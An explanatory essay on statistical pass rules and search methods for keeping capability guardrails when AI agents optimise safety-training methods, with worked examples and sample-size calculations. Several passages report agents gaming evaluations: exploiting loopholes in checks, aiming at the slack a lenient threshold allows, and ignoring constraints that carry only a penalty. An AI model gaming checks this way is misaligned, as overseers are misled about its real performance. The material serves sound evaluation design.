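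With a tenth of the data, the interval would be about three times as wide, from −1.8% to 1.4%. The feature would still pass the significant-drop rule but would fail the non-inferiority rule. Spotify points out that everything can look neutral if the interval is wide enough, and its software labels the two results differently. According to Spotify's *Guardrail metrics and NIMs*, the best label a metric without a margin can get is "has not deteriorated", which means only that the experiment detected no harm. A metric with a margin can get "non-inferior", which is positive evidence that any loss is tolerable, or "possibly inferior" if the interval crosses the margin.

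Spotify prefers the non-inferiority rule, but its page *What is a Guardrail Metric?* recommends that teams with no experience of guardrails start by looking for clear drops, because they tend to set margins too tight or too loose. Spotify's reason for later moving on to the non-inferiority rule is that the main risk with a guardrail is missing a real regression.

Even when a metric has a margin, Spotify's software also checks for a significant drop, and Spotify advises against launching a feature that stays within the margin but has clearly made the metric worse. Under the FDA's non-inferiority standard, by contrast, a drug can be measurably worse than the old one and still pass. Spotify's extra check suits an optimised search badly because the search is expected to use the loss it is permitted. With a long enough test, that loss would show up as a significant drop, and the check would reject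 almost every good candidate.

The length of the test affects each rule differently. The largest measured loss that passes is m under the point-estimate rule, z × SE under the significant-drop rule and m − z × SE under the non-inferiority rule. The significant-drop rule doesn't include the permitted loss, so its tolerance depends only on the noise, and shortening the test loosens the guardrail without changing the stated threshold. A long enough test makes this rule too strict, because even losses too small to matter become significant. For a model scoring 70% and a margin of three points, the significant-drop rule becomes stricter than the non-inferiority rule at about 5,000 questions per model.

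Neither statistical rule works if the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Through the looking glass* explains why this matters more when the aim is to show that a treatment is no worse than the standard. An insensitive trial will probably fail to show that a drug is better, but it can easily make a useless drug look as good as the standard. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

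Chen and colleagues met the same problem in arithmetic. When small models had to give a final answer without any working, their accuracy fell so low that there was little room to detect a further loss, so the researchers let the models write out their steps. Another safeguard is to run the pass rule on a deliberately damaged model and confirm that the model fails. A placebo group serves the same purpose in the three-group trials that the European Medicines Agency considers scientifically ideal.

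### The capability check in the main study

Chen and colleagues used a form of the significant-drop rule for the capability check in their main study. The check used a fixed set of 300 MMLU, 200 GSM8K and 200 IFEval items. The evaluator rejected a method only if the model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. The over-refusal gate in the ten-failure searches worked the same way.

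Requiring the two intervals to separate is more lenient than an ordinary test for a drop. The loss must exceed 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference uses the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. When the two errors are about equal, the loss has to be about 40% larger for the intervals to separate than for the direct test to detect it. The FDA describes a common method for drug trials that also adds the two standard errors, and calls it conservative. In those trials the company has to prove that its drug works, so a larger error makes approval harder, whereas under a significant-drop rule a larger error makes passing easier.

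The ten winning methods had uneven losses. MMLU held steady or rose for eight of the ten and GSM8K for seven, though the reward-hacking winner lost 10.0 points and the social-bias winner 5.0. IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten. It fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points for the winners on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

All ten methods passed. Chen and colleagues say that a drop must exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the check rejects a method, so the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". A direct test of the drop would have been harder to pass. On 200 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most 5 points, so any drop of more than 9.8 points is significant at the usual 5% level. The method with the largest IFEval drop would have failed, and so would the reward-hacking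 winner, which lost 10.0 points.

The ten results are also stronger evidence together than individually. If training had no effect on instruction-following and the measurements were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. The measurements aren't fully independent, because the ten winners share five untrained models and one set of prompts, but the methods very probably did reduce the models' ability to follow instructions.

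The five large drops are close to the largest that the check would pass, as one would expect if the agents were using up the slack the rule gave them in practice. This isn't proof, because half an hour of safety training might cause drops that large in a small model anyway.

Chen and colleagues say they wanted tests large enough to give intervals that would catch a real regression, but small enough to finish within minutes on one graphics processor, because the evaluator reran the whole set for every submitted method. A short test is a sensible screen for a search that evaluated well over a thousand models, but a longer test of the few winning methods would have added little computing time.

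### The worked example with 200 questions

The worked example shows how much the same check can miss. Suppose each model answers 200 questions, the permitted loss is three points, and every measured score equals the true one. The significant-drop rule is the overlap check from the main study. The non-inferiority rule uses a one-sided 5% level and treats the two models' scores as independent, as if each had answered its own set of questions.

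| Strength s | Retain accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) | Point estimate | Significant drop | Largest loss not ruled out (points) | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 63.6 to 76.4 | pass | pass | 7.5 | fail |
| 0.25 | 69.25 | 62.9 to 75.6 | pass | pass | 8.3 | fail |
| 0.5 | 67 | 60.5 to 73.5 | pass | pass | 10.6 | fail |
| 0.75 | 63.25 | 56.6 to 69.9 | fail | pass | 14.5 | fail |
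| 1 | 58 | 51.2 to 64.8 | fail | pass | 19.8 | fail |

The point-estimate rule gives the intended answer, s = 0.5, although only because the example leaves out chance errors.

The significant-drop rule passes the model at every strength. At full strength (s = 1), the model has lost 12 points, four times the permitted loss, but it passes because its interval, which extends up to 64.8%, overlaps the untrained model's, which starts at 63.6%. The rule's effective threshold is about 57%, ten points below the stated threshold, so a search would choose s = 1, as it would with no guardrail. A direct test of the difference would reject full strength, but its effective threshold is still only about 61%. The best passing strength under that test would be 0.88, with a safety score of 98.5.

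No candidate passes the non-inferiority rule, not even a copy of the untrained model. The test has so few questions that the data can't rule out a 7.5-point loss even when a model has lost nothing. To pass, a candidate would have to score 4.5 points above the untrained model. Failing this rule is therefore no evidence that a model is worse, and a researcher who sees every candidate fail should first suspect that the test is too short.

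### How many questions a margin needs

Two requirements determine the number of questions. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin should pass only 5% of the time, and a candidate with no loss should pass 80% of the time, which is the test's *power*. To meet the first requirement, the pass threshold must be 1.645 standard errors above −m. For a candidate with no loss to pass 80% of the time, its true difference of zero must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The margin must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors.

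If the two models answer separate sets of n questions, the variance of the difference is 2p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.7 and a margin of three points, this gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.42/0.03² ≈ 2,900 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number a great deal. Each question then counts as +1 if only the candidate gets it right, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if they agree. Questions on which the models agree add nothing to the noise. If the models differ on 10% of the questions and have the same accuracy overall, the variance of the difference is 0.10/n, and

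n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10/0.03² ≈ 690 questions.

The 0.42 in the earlier formula is the share of questions on which two unrelated models with 70% accuracy would differ. A lightly retrained model agrees with its original far more often. The researcher has to check the assumed 10%, since heavier training changes more answers. If the models differ on 20% of the questions, the test needs about 1,370 questions.

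Chen and colleagues gave every model the same questions, so they could have compared the answers question by question without collecting more data. Their check compares two separate intervals instead, which discards the pairing. In the worked example, though, pairing alone would not make a 200-question test precise enough. With disagreement on 10% of the questions, the test still can't rule out a loss of 3.7 points in a harmless model.

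The required number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a one-point margin needs nine times as many as a three-point margin, about 26,000 per model without pairing and 6,200 with it. The full MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, so only the paired version is possible there. By the unpaired formula, 200 questions give 80% power for a margin of about 11 points, which is close to the drop that Chen and colleagues say their check can detect.

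Each test needs more data when a method must pass several guardrails. If a harmless method has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all three is 51%. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,070 paired questions per test instead of 690. Spotify adjusts for this in its own experiments, although doing so requires more data for every guardrail metric.

These figures apply to a candidate with no true loss, but an optimised candidate usually has some. At s = 0.25 the true loss is 0.75 points. This leaves 2.25 points of the margin, so the paired test needs about 1,220 questions for the same power. At s = 0.5 the loss equals the margin, so the candidate passes 5% of the time however many questions the test has.

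A search under the non-inferiority rule therefore has to stop short of the threshold. With 690 paired questions, the largest measured loss that passes is about one point. A strength of 0.29 produces that loss and gives a safety score of about 50 instead of 75. With 6,900 questions, the largest measured loss that passes rises to about 2.4 points and the safety score to 69. The longer test lets the researcher accept a stronger setting with the same confidence that the loss is under three points.

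## Enforcing the threshold by rejecting candidates

The pass rule gives a verdict on one candidate at a time, and the search still needs a way to act on it. The simplest is a *filter*, which throws out every candidate that fails. It repeats five steps:

1. Propose a candidate.
2. Measure its target score and its guardrail metric.
3. Apply the pass rule to the measured values.
4. If the candidate fails, discard it or set its score to zero.
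5. If it passes and beats the best score so far, make it the new best.

Zero works as a penalty only if no passing candidate can score lower. It suited Chen and colleagues because their geometric mean never falls below zero. Searches in which passing candidates can score below zero need a larger penalty. In Google's AlphaEvolve system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test scores each version. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, suggests a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail basic checks.

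Four candidates from the worked example show what a filter does. To keep things simple, the measured values equal the true ones.

| Strength s | Safety score S | Retain accuracy R (%) | Shortfall from 67% (points) | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.75 | 69.25 | none | 43.75 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 68.08 | none | 64 |
| 0.55 | 79.75 | 66.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 60.28 | 6.72 | 0 |

The winner is s = 0.4, with a safety score of 64.

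### Why filters suit searches by AI agents

A filter needs only a test result for each candidate, not the gradient that ordinary neural-network training needs, which measures how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the score. A filter therefore works when the candidate is a whole training method written in code, and when the guardrail metric is a count of refusals or another model's judgement.

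A filter also rejects any candidate that misses the threshold, however high its target score. Suppose a search instead subtracts five points from the target score for every point of safety shortfall. The candidate at s = 0.9 then scores 99 − 5 × 6.72 = 65.4 and beats the passing candidate at s = 0.4. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may find it can score higher by ignoring a constraint when the constraint is only a penalty. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* therefore recommends a hard gate for correctness and feasibility, and calls it the main defence against an agent gaming the metric.

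Filters can also save computing time. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), users can arrange tests in a cascade, so that a program reaches each harder stage only after doing well enough in the earlier ones. If the guardrail test is faster than the safety test, running it first saves the time of scoring candidates that would fail anyway.

However, a filter rejects only the violations its check can detect. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and sometimes found it exploiting loopholes. In some problems a function had to be positive everywhere, but the check tested it only at selected points, so a function that was negative between those points could pass.

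### What rejection throws away

In the table, the candidate at s = 0.55 missed the threshold by 0.63 points and the one at s = 0.9 missed it by 6.72, but both have a filtered score of zero. A search that uses only that score can't distinguish them. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* describes this as a plateau on which many candidates tie, so AlphaEvolve has no good basis for choosing which program to modify next.

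Georgiev and colleagues searched for ways to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. An obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, with minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

Rejection can also discard a better method. For example, an agent might first try the earlier variant that does half the damage, with R = 70 − 6s², at full strength. Retain accuracy would be 64%, so the filter would reject the variant and keep the original method at s = 0.4. The variant would have passed with a safety score of 91 if the agent had lowered its strength to 0.7.

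Something similar may have happened to the human competitors in the study by Chen and colleagues. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten alignment failures, and gave zero to any idea that failed the capability check. On three of the seven failures, no idea scored above zero. The safety researchers could not revise their ideas, so a method that needed only a gentler setting would have scored the same as one that did not work at all.

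Rejecting candidates can also stall the search. The lecture notes *Constraint-Handling* (2013) call outright rejection the "death penalty" and describe it as generating new candidates until one is feasible. If a share q of candidates is feasible, this takes 1/q candidates on average, or 50 when q is 2%. If each candidate takes half an hour to train, finding a feasible one takes about a day of computing.

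Stopping rules make stalling worse. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a system that improves a library of security advice for coding agents one revision at a time, keeps a revision only if it meets an acceptance criterion, and ends the run after ten rejections in a row. If one proposal in ten were acceptable, the next ten would all fail about 35% of the time, and the run would end with good revisions still to be found.

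When no candidate passes the guardrail, a search can ignore the target score until it finds one that does. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) does this in its first phase, which only reduces the constraint violation. This phase is rarely needed when the guardrail limits how much worse a metric can get than the untrained model's, because the untrained model itself passes. It is more useful when the guardrail requires an improvement that no candidate has yet achieved.

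### Ranking the failures

Instead of giving every failure the same score, a search can rank failures by how close they came. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, does this with three rules. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, compares them in pairs, and makes new candidates by combining and altering the winners. In each comparison:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
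2. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the higher target score wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

A single formula gives the same order. Deb minimises a cost, so for a score to be maximised the signs change:

F(x) = S(x) if R(x) ≥ t, and otherwise F(x) = S_worst − (t − R(x)),

where S_worst is the lowest target score among the feasible candidates in the population. In the table, S_worst is 43.75. The candidate at s = 0.55 therefore gets 43.75 − 0.63 = 43.12, and the one at s = 0.9 gets 43.75 − 6.72 = 37.03. The full ranking is 0.4, 0.25, 0.55, 0.9. A search that works from it can tell that 0.55 is a better starting point than 0.9, yet neither can beat a candidate that passes.

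The rules never weigh target score against violation, so nobody has to choose a penalty weight. Deb showed how much that choice can matter on a standard engineering problem, designing a welded beam. With a small penalty weight, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With large weights, every run found a feasible design, but in most runs the best one was more than 50% away from the best known cost.

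Deb attributes the second result to the first feasible design having such an advantage that its descendants took over the population. His own rules carry the same risk, since a feasible candidate always beats an infeasible one, so he added a mechanism that keeps the feasible candidates different from one another. On nine test problems, the complete method repeatedly came closer to the true optimum than earlier published results had.

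Violations of several guardrails need a common scale before they can be added up, because a one-point shortfall in accuracy isn't comparable with a one-point rise in a refusal rating. Deb rescales each constraint, which brings back a small judgement about their relative importance, but this affects only how failing candidates compare with each other.

### Searching along the boundary

If the best passing solution is probably at the threshold, a search can focus there. In the 1990s, evolutionary computation researchers Marc Schoenauer and Zbigniew Michalewicz proposed ways of altering candidates that keep them exactly on the boundary between feasible and infeasible solutions.

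For example, a method might have two parameters, a and b, and a retain accuracy of (70 − 12ab)%. If the threshold is 67%, the boundary is where ab = 0.25. Starting from a = b = 0.5, the search can double one parameter and halve the other to reach (1, 0.25) or (0.25, 1). All three candidates have a retain accuracy of 67%, so the search only has to compare their safety scores.

This needs a formula for the boundary, which a search over training methods doesn't have, but the search can still approach the boundary by trial. In the worked example, s = 0.4 passes and s = 0.55 fails, so the boundary lies between them. The midpoint, 0.475, passes. The next midpoint, 0.5125, fails, and the one after that, 0.49375, passes with a safety score of 74.4. These three extra tests recover nearly all of the 11 points that the filter missed.

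Searching along the boundary gains nothing when the constraint isn't active.

### Weighting the gain by the chance of passing

When each test takes a lot of time or money, it helps to predict results before running it. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the result for any untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tests the setting with the largest *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero improvement.

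A common way of including a guardrail, which Letham and colleagues trace to work from 1998, multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the candidate is feasible:

value of testing x = E[max(0, S(x) − S_best)] × P(R(x) ≥ t).

Here S_best is the score of the best feasible candidate so far. The formula assumes that the prediction errors for S and R are independent.

In the worked example, the best feasible score so far is 64. Suppose the model predicts safety scores exactly and has the right average prediction for retain accuracy, but with a standard error of either 0.5 or 2 points. Four possible next candidates then compare as follows:

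| Strength s | Gain over 64 | Chance of passing (error 0.5) | Value | Chance of passing (error 2) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 87% | 5.0 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 0.48 | 8.96 | 68% | 6.1 | 55% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 50% | 5.5 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 15.75 | 10% | 1.6 | 38% | 5.9 |

The search picks s = 0.48, just inside the threshold, with the accurate model and s = 0.55 with the vaguer one. The second candidate will probably fail, but its larger gain makes up for the lower chance of passing. The search therefore picks riskier candidates when it has less information about where the threshold lies. Unlike with a plain filter, a failed candidate is still useful because its measured retain accuracy improves the next prediction.

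### When nobody knows which candidates passed

When guardrail measurements are noisy, nobody can be sure which candidate sets S_best. One workaround is to use the best candidate that has, say, at least a 95% probability of being feasible. Letham and colleagues point out that this can lead a search to keep retesting a high-scoring candidate until its probability of being feasible rises above that level.

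Their own method, *noisy expected improvement*, averages over the possibilities. Write S₁…Sₙ and R₁…Rₙ for the unknown true values of the n candidates tested so far. Then

NEI(x) = ∫∫ EI(x | S₁…Sₙ, R₁…Rₙ) p(S₁…Sₙ | data) p(R₁…Rₙ | data) dR dS,

where EI is the value from the earlier formula, calculated as if those true values were known. In practice, the program draws a plausible set of true values, works out which candidates would be feasible, calculates the value of testing x, and repeats. It then takes the average.

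Suppose the candidate at s = 0.55 measured 66.37%, with a standard error of one point. Its true retain accuracy has about a 26% chance of being at least 67%, so it counts as feasible in about a quarter of the draws. In those draws, a new candidate has to beat a score of 79.75. In most of the others, it has to beat 64. If a draw contains no feasible candidate, the method measures improvement from a fixed penalty. The larger the penalty, the more the search favours candidates that are likely to meet the threshold.

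Letham and colleagues compared their method with three others on four synthetic problems, with 50 noisy evaluations per run and 100 runs per problem. Their method found the best feasible solutions on three problems and tied with another method on the fourth. An overly strict pass rule can stall even a sophisticated search. One of the other methods, from the Spearmint package, required the current best to be feasible with at least 99% probability. Often no candidate met that standard, and the program then ignored the objective and looked only for candidates likely to pass.

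They also ran two real experiments at Facebook. One tuned six settings of a ranking system to raise one metric while keeping another above a lower bound, and the two metrics conflicted strongly. After an initial batch of 31 configurations, the method proposed three more, all near the constraint boundary. One was feasible and beat both the existing system and the whole first batch. The other experiment tuned seven compiler settings to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. The median probability of being feasible rose from 0.77 in the 30 initial configurations to 0.89 in the 70 that the method chose.

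Noisy expected improvement assigns no value to testing a candidate that is certain to fail, even if the result would help to predict others. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, instead value a test by how much it would reduce the remaining potential for improvement across the feasible region, so their search may deliberately test an infeasible point. Their method also works when the guardrail returns only pass or fail, because it fits a model that predicts that result.

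Ungredda and Branke (2021), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Constrained Problems*, likewise consider more than the candidate being tested, and value a test by how much it is expected to improve the final recommendation. In noise-free trials on three synthetic problems, their method beat every rival on two and tied with one rival on the third.

All these methods need candidates that can be described by a short list of numbers. They would suit a search over training strength, learning rate and data mix. When an agent writes a new training method each time, there is no such list, so a language model has to guess what to try next from earlier results. How good its guesses are depends on the information it gets about the failures.

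### What agent systems do with failed candidates

In the original AlphaEvolve, the user writes the evaluation function and so decides what happens to programs that fail. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for large graphs with some property, where the function checks the property and returns the graph's size. A language model can grade programs on qualities that are hard to write into such a function, like simplicity. The user can add the grade to the scores or discard programs that don't meet the criterion. The prompt for each new program includes earlier programs with their scores.

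AlphaEvolve is Google's evolutionary code optimisation service. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* splits the checks on candidate programs into stages. Code that is invalid or unsafe gets a huge flat penalty, while code that runs but fails some tests gets a penalty based on the share it passes. Google Cloud notes that if a program passes four tests out of five but gets no score, AlphaEvolve ignores it and loses useful feedback.

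Google recommends a hard gate for feasibility on one page, but says on another that even hard constraints work better as penalties that reflect how close a program came to meeting them. Deb's ranking satisfies both of these seemingly conflicting recommendations, provided that every possible failing candidate scores below every possible passing one. In the worked example, a simple version gives passing candidates their safety score and failing candidates the negative of their shortfall, so s = 0.55 gets −0.63 and s = 0.9 gets −6.72.

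OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, keeps an archive divided into cells by features such as program length. In the search that *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes, a program enters a cell only if it passes the tests and beats the program already there. The paper also records invalid output separately from low quality. A rejected program can still be useful because, according to *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026), OpenEvolve gives the language model error messages as text alongside a numerical score.

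Some searches also filter candidates on requirements unrelated to correctness. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style search to find programs that shorten prompts, and rejects any program whose compression falls outside a target range. Without that filter, a program could keep its accuracy high by barely shortening the prompts.

Some systems keep a record of the candidates they reject. *EvoViM* (2026), which evolves programs for visual agents, adopts a revision only if it passes a gate, and allows one retry after a failure. The feedback for the next revision includes a list of earlier attempts, including the rejected ones. The search in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) archives every design it has evaluated, even those that others beat on every measure, along with a diagnosis of what went wrong.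 With either kind of record, a later proposal could have tried the half-damage method that failed at full strength again at a lower strength.

Anthropic's A3 agent reverses the usual roles of the metrics. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) allowed the model to misbehave on fewer than 5% of harmful queries and to lose no more than 1% on capability benchmarks. Within those limits, the agent chose training settings and the mix of data to minimise over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that discards failing runs. The agent used the results of every earlier run to choose the next settings.

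This mattered in the switch from one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to another, Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed recipe with the Qwen settings cut Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent prevented this collapse by devoting 85% of the training data to general material, but that left little room to reduce sycophantic failures, which fell by only a little over two percentage points. On Qwen, one A3 model had a sycophancy failure rate of 5.3% on unfamiliar kinds of question, above the 5% limit.

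### How much to tell the search

Whoever runs a search has to decide whether to give the agent only the guardrail verdict, the measured value, or the distance from the threshold. If the agent has the threshold, the measured value and the distance are equivalent, because it can calculate either from the other. Otherwise, the distance is more informative.

Detailed feedback speeds up the search. With verdicts alone, an agent needed three more tests after the candidates at s = 0.4 and 0.55 to reach a safety score of 74.4. An agent that also knows their retain accuracies, 68.08% and 66.37%, can interpolate linearly to estimate that accuracy crosses 67% at s = 0.495. A single test there gives a safety score of 74.5.

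The same information lets the agent stop almost exactly at the threshold. The candidate at s = 0.495 has a retain accuracy of 67.06%, so a very small measurement error could hide a failure. A compromise is to report the shortfall for candidates that fail and only the verdict for those that pass. This preserves the information in near misses without revealing how much slack a passing candidate has. But an agent could still estimate from the shortfalls at 0.55 and 0.9 alone that the threshold lies at about s = 0.51.

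In their main study, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score for each safety benchmark but only a pass or fail for capability. This made the threshold harder to aim for, though agents could still find it through repeated attempts. Half of the winning methods still reduced instruction-following by almost as much as the check allowed.

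## Enforcing the threshold with a Lagrange multiplier

A filter applies only to finished candidates. When the search is a single training run, the threshold can also apply during training. The *Lagrangian method* does this by adding the guardrail violation, weighted by λ, to the training objective and adjusting λ as training proceeds.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The method starts from the Lagrangian, L(x, λ) = S(x) + λ(R(x) − t), and alternates two steps:

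1. Adjust the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(t − R(x))).
2. Adjust the model: x ← x + η′(∇S(x) + λ∇R(x)).

η and η′ are step sizes. If the guardrail value is below the threshold, t − R(x) is positive and λ rises, so the next model step puts more weight on the guardrail. If it is above the threshold, λ falls, though never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

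Setting η to zero gives the more common method of picking a weight c in advance and maximising S + cR. In the worked example, the best strength for a given weight is s = 200/(200 + 24c).

| Fixed weight c | Strength s | Retain accuracy R (%) | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| 8.3 | 0.50 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

The only right weight is 8.3, the shadow price, which nobody knows before solving the problem. A weight of 5 misses the threshold by 1.7 points, and a weight of 12 meets it with a point to spare but loses almost ten points of safety.

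The multiplier update converges to this value of λ. Suppose λ starts at 5, η is 2, and the model trains to completion before each change in λ. The first model's retain accuracy is 1.69 points short of the threshold, so λ rises to 8.37. The second model's retain accuracy is 67.01%, so λ drops slightly, and it soon settles at 8.33 with retain accuracy at 67%. If λ starts at 12 instead, it falls to 10.0, then 9.0, then 8.5, and also settles at 8.33.

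Without such an update, people tune the weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network in which at least half the weights had to be zero, and needed seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that came within a percentage point of that target. A constrained method can do this in one run. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. No penalty weight they tried hit the target, while the multiplier method hit it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. Unlike the penalty weight, the step size doesn't change which problem is being solved, only how well the method solves it.

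They also object that fixed weights reduce accountability. Lowering a penalty weight from 8 to 5 looks like routine tuning, although it has a similar effect to lowering a threshold from 67% to 65%, which others can see and dispute.

### Oscillation around the line

Training a large model to completion before every change in λ would cost too much, so in practice the two steps alternate one for one. The multiplier then lags behind the model. This is what happens in the worked example when training starts from the untrained model with λ = 0, η = 4 and η′ = 0.001:

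| Step | Multiplier λ | Strength s | Retain accuracy R (%) | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.488 | 67.14 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.605 | 65.60 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 0.456 | 67.50 | 70.4 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 0.517 | 66.80 | 76.6 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 0.494 | 67.07 | 74.4 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 0.502 | 66.98 | 75.2 |

The constraint has slack for the first few steps, so λ stays at zero and the model moves towards full strength. It crosses the threshold before λ starts to rise. λ then grows too large before it pulls the model back, so retain accuracy overshoots in the other direction. The swings shrink, but a run that stops at step 12 or step 20 returns an infeasible model. Its safety score is above 75, the best any feasible model can reach, so anyone who checked only the score would think the run had succeeded.

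How much these swings matter depends on the application. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) deals with agents that learn by acting, where every swing below the threshold is unsafe behaviour during training. For a language model that nobody uses until training ends, only the version that is kept has to meet the threshold.

Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. They added terms that respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing. A simpler version adds just one term. Write v for the current shortfall, t − R, and v₋ for the shortfall one step earlier:

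λ ← max(0, λ + ηv + ω(v − v₋)).

When the shortfall is shrinking, the last term is negative, so λ ends up lower than under the ordinary update. In the run above, the shortfall shrank from 1.40 points after step 5 to 0.43 after step 6. The ordinary update still raised λ from 10.3 to 12.0, although λ was already too high. Adding the last term at that step, with ω = 4, would have lowered λ to 8.1.

### The augmented Lagrangian

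An older remedy, from 1969, changes the objective. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty on the square of the shortfall to the usual term:

S(x) − λv(x) − (c/2)v(x)².

This formula applies while λ + cv is positive. Once the model has enough slack to make λ + cv negative, the guardrail stops affecting training. The formula's slope, λ + cv, is the guardrail's effective weight, so that weight rises as soon as the model crosses the threshold, before λ is updated. After each round of training, λ is set to the effective weight: λ ← max(0, λ + cv).

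With c = 10 and λ starting at zero, three rounds of the worked example give retain accuracies of 66.33%, 66.87% and 66.97%, while λ rises to 6.7, 8.0 and 8.3. All three models miss the threshold, but by less each time. With the squared penalty alone, accuracy would stay at 66.33%, because holding the model at the threshold takes a pressure of 8.3 and the penalty's pressure falls to zero there. The multiplier supplies that pressure even when there is no shortfall.

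*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the braked update and the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of models if the constraint is an equality, and can settle at the same solutions if it is an inequality. This result gives the braked update convergence guarantees it had lacked, but only when training takes one ordinary gradient step for each change in λ. For other schedules, the paper recommends the augmented Lagrangian. A larger ω damps the swings more, but can make the training problem numerically harder.

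Neither version adds much computation to the multiplier update. Each stores one extra number per guardrail, and the update uses a value that training has already calculated.

### Solutions that no fixed weight can reach

In the worked example, a fixed weight would work if we knew the right value, but in some problems no fixed weight works. Suppose a search has three options: the untrained model (safety 0, retain accuracy 70%), a mild method (20 and 67%) and a drastic one (100 and 58%). With a threshold of 67%, the mild method is the best feasible choice. It scores higher than the untrained model on S + cR only if c is below 6.7, and higher than the drastic method only if c is above 8.9, so no single weight selects it.

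A weighted sum cannot select the mild method because it lies below the straight line between the other two on a plot of safety against retain accuracy. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer envelope of the trade-off curve, so it misses any stretch where the curve sags inwards (is not concave). Ramirez and colleagues give the smooth example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level under 1. Every weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which uses none of the allowance. One would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out whether a real trade-off curve sags near the threshold.

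Letting λ vary is not enough to fix this. With the three options above, the drastic method scores best under the ordinary Lagrangian whenever λ is below 8.3, and the untrained model scores best whenever it is above, so the search would jump between the two. Adding the squared penalty makes the mild method score best. With λ = 8 and c = 10, the drastic method loses 72 + 405 = 477 points for its nine-point shortfall, while the untrained model scores about 3 and the mild method 20. In the cosine example too, the multiplier method found the solution only when the squared penalty was strong enough.

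### Unlearning with a cap on retain loss

Researchers now test these methods on machine unlearning, because it always involves one set of data to forget and another to keep. Entesari and colleagues minimise a forget loss while keeping the retain loss at or below (1 + a) times its starting value, where a is the permitted fractional increase. A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word).

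The forget loss is the squared gap between the highest and the average of the raw scores that the model assigns to all possible next tokens. It reaches zero when the model assigns every token the same probability. Gradient ascent instead maximises a loss that has no upper limit, which can make training unstable.

The algorithm, Primal-Dual Unlearning or PDU, has two phases:

1. For a few passes through the data, train the model on the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss, with λ fixed.
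2. After that, follow each model step with a multiplier step that raises λ if the retain loss on the current batch is above the cap and lowers it otherwise.

Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictional authors, and had each model forget a tenth of the data. In the table, utility measures how well the model still answers other questions, and forget success measures how poorly it answers the forgotten ones. Both scores combine several metrics and run from 0 to 1. The last column is for a model trained without the forgotten data.

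| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Forget success before | Forget success after | Forget success, never trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.194 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.083 | 0.914 | 0.694 |
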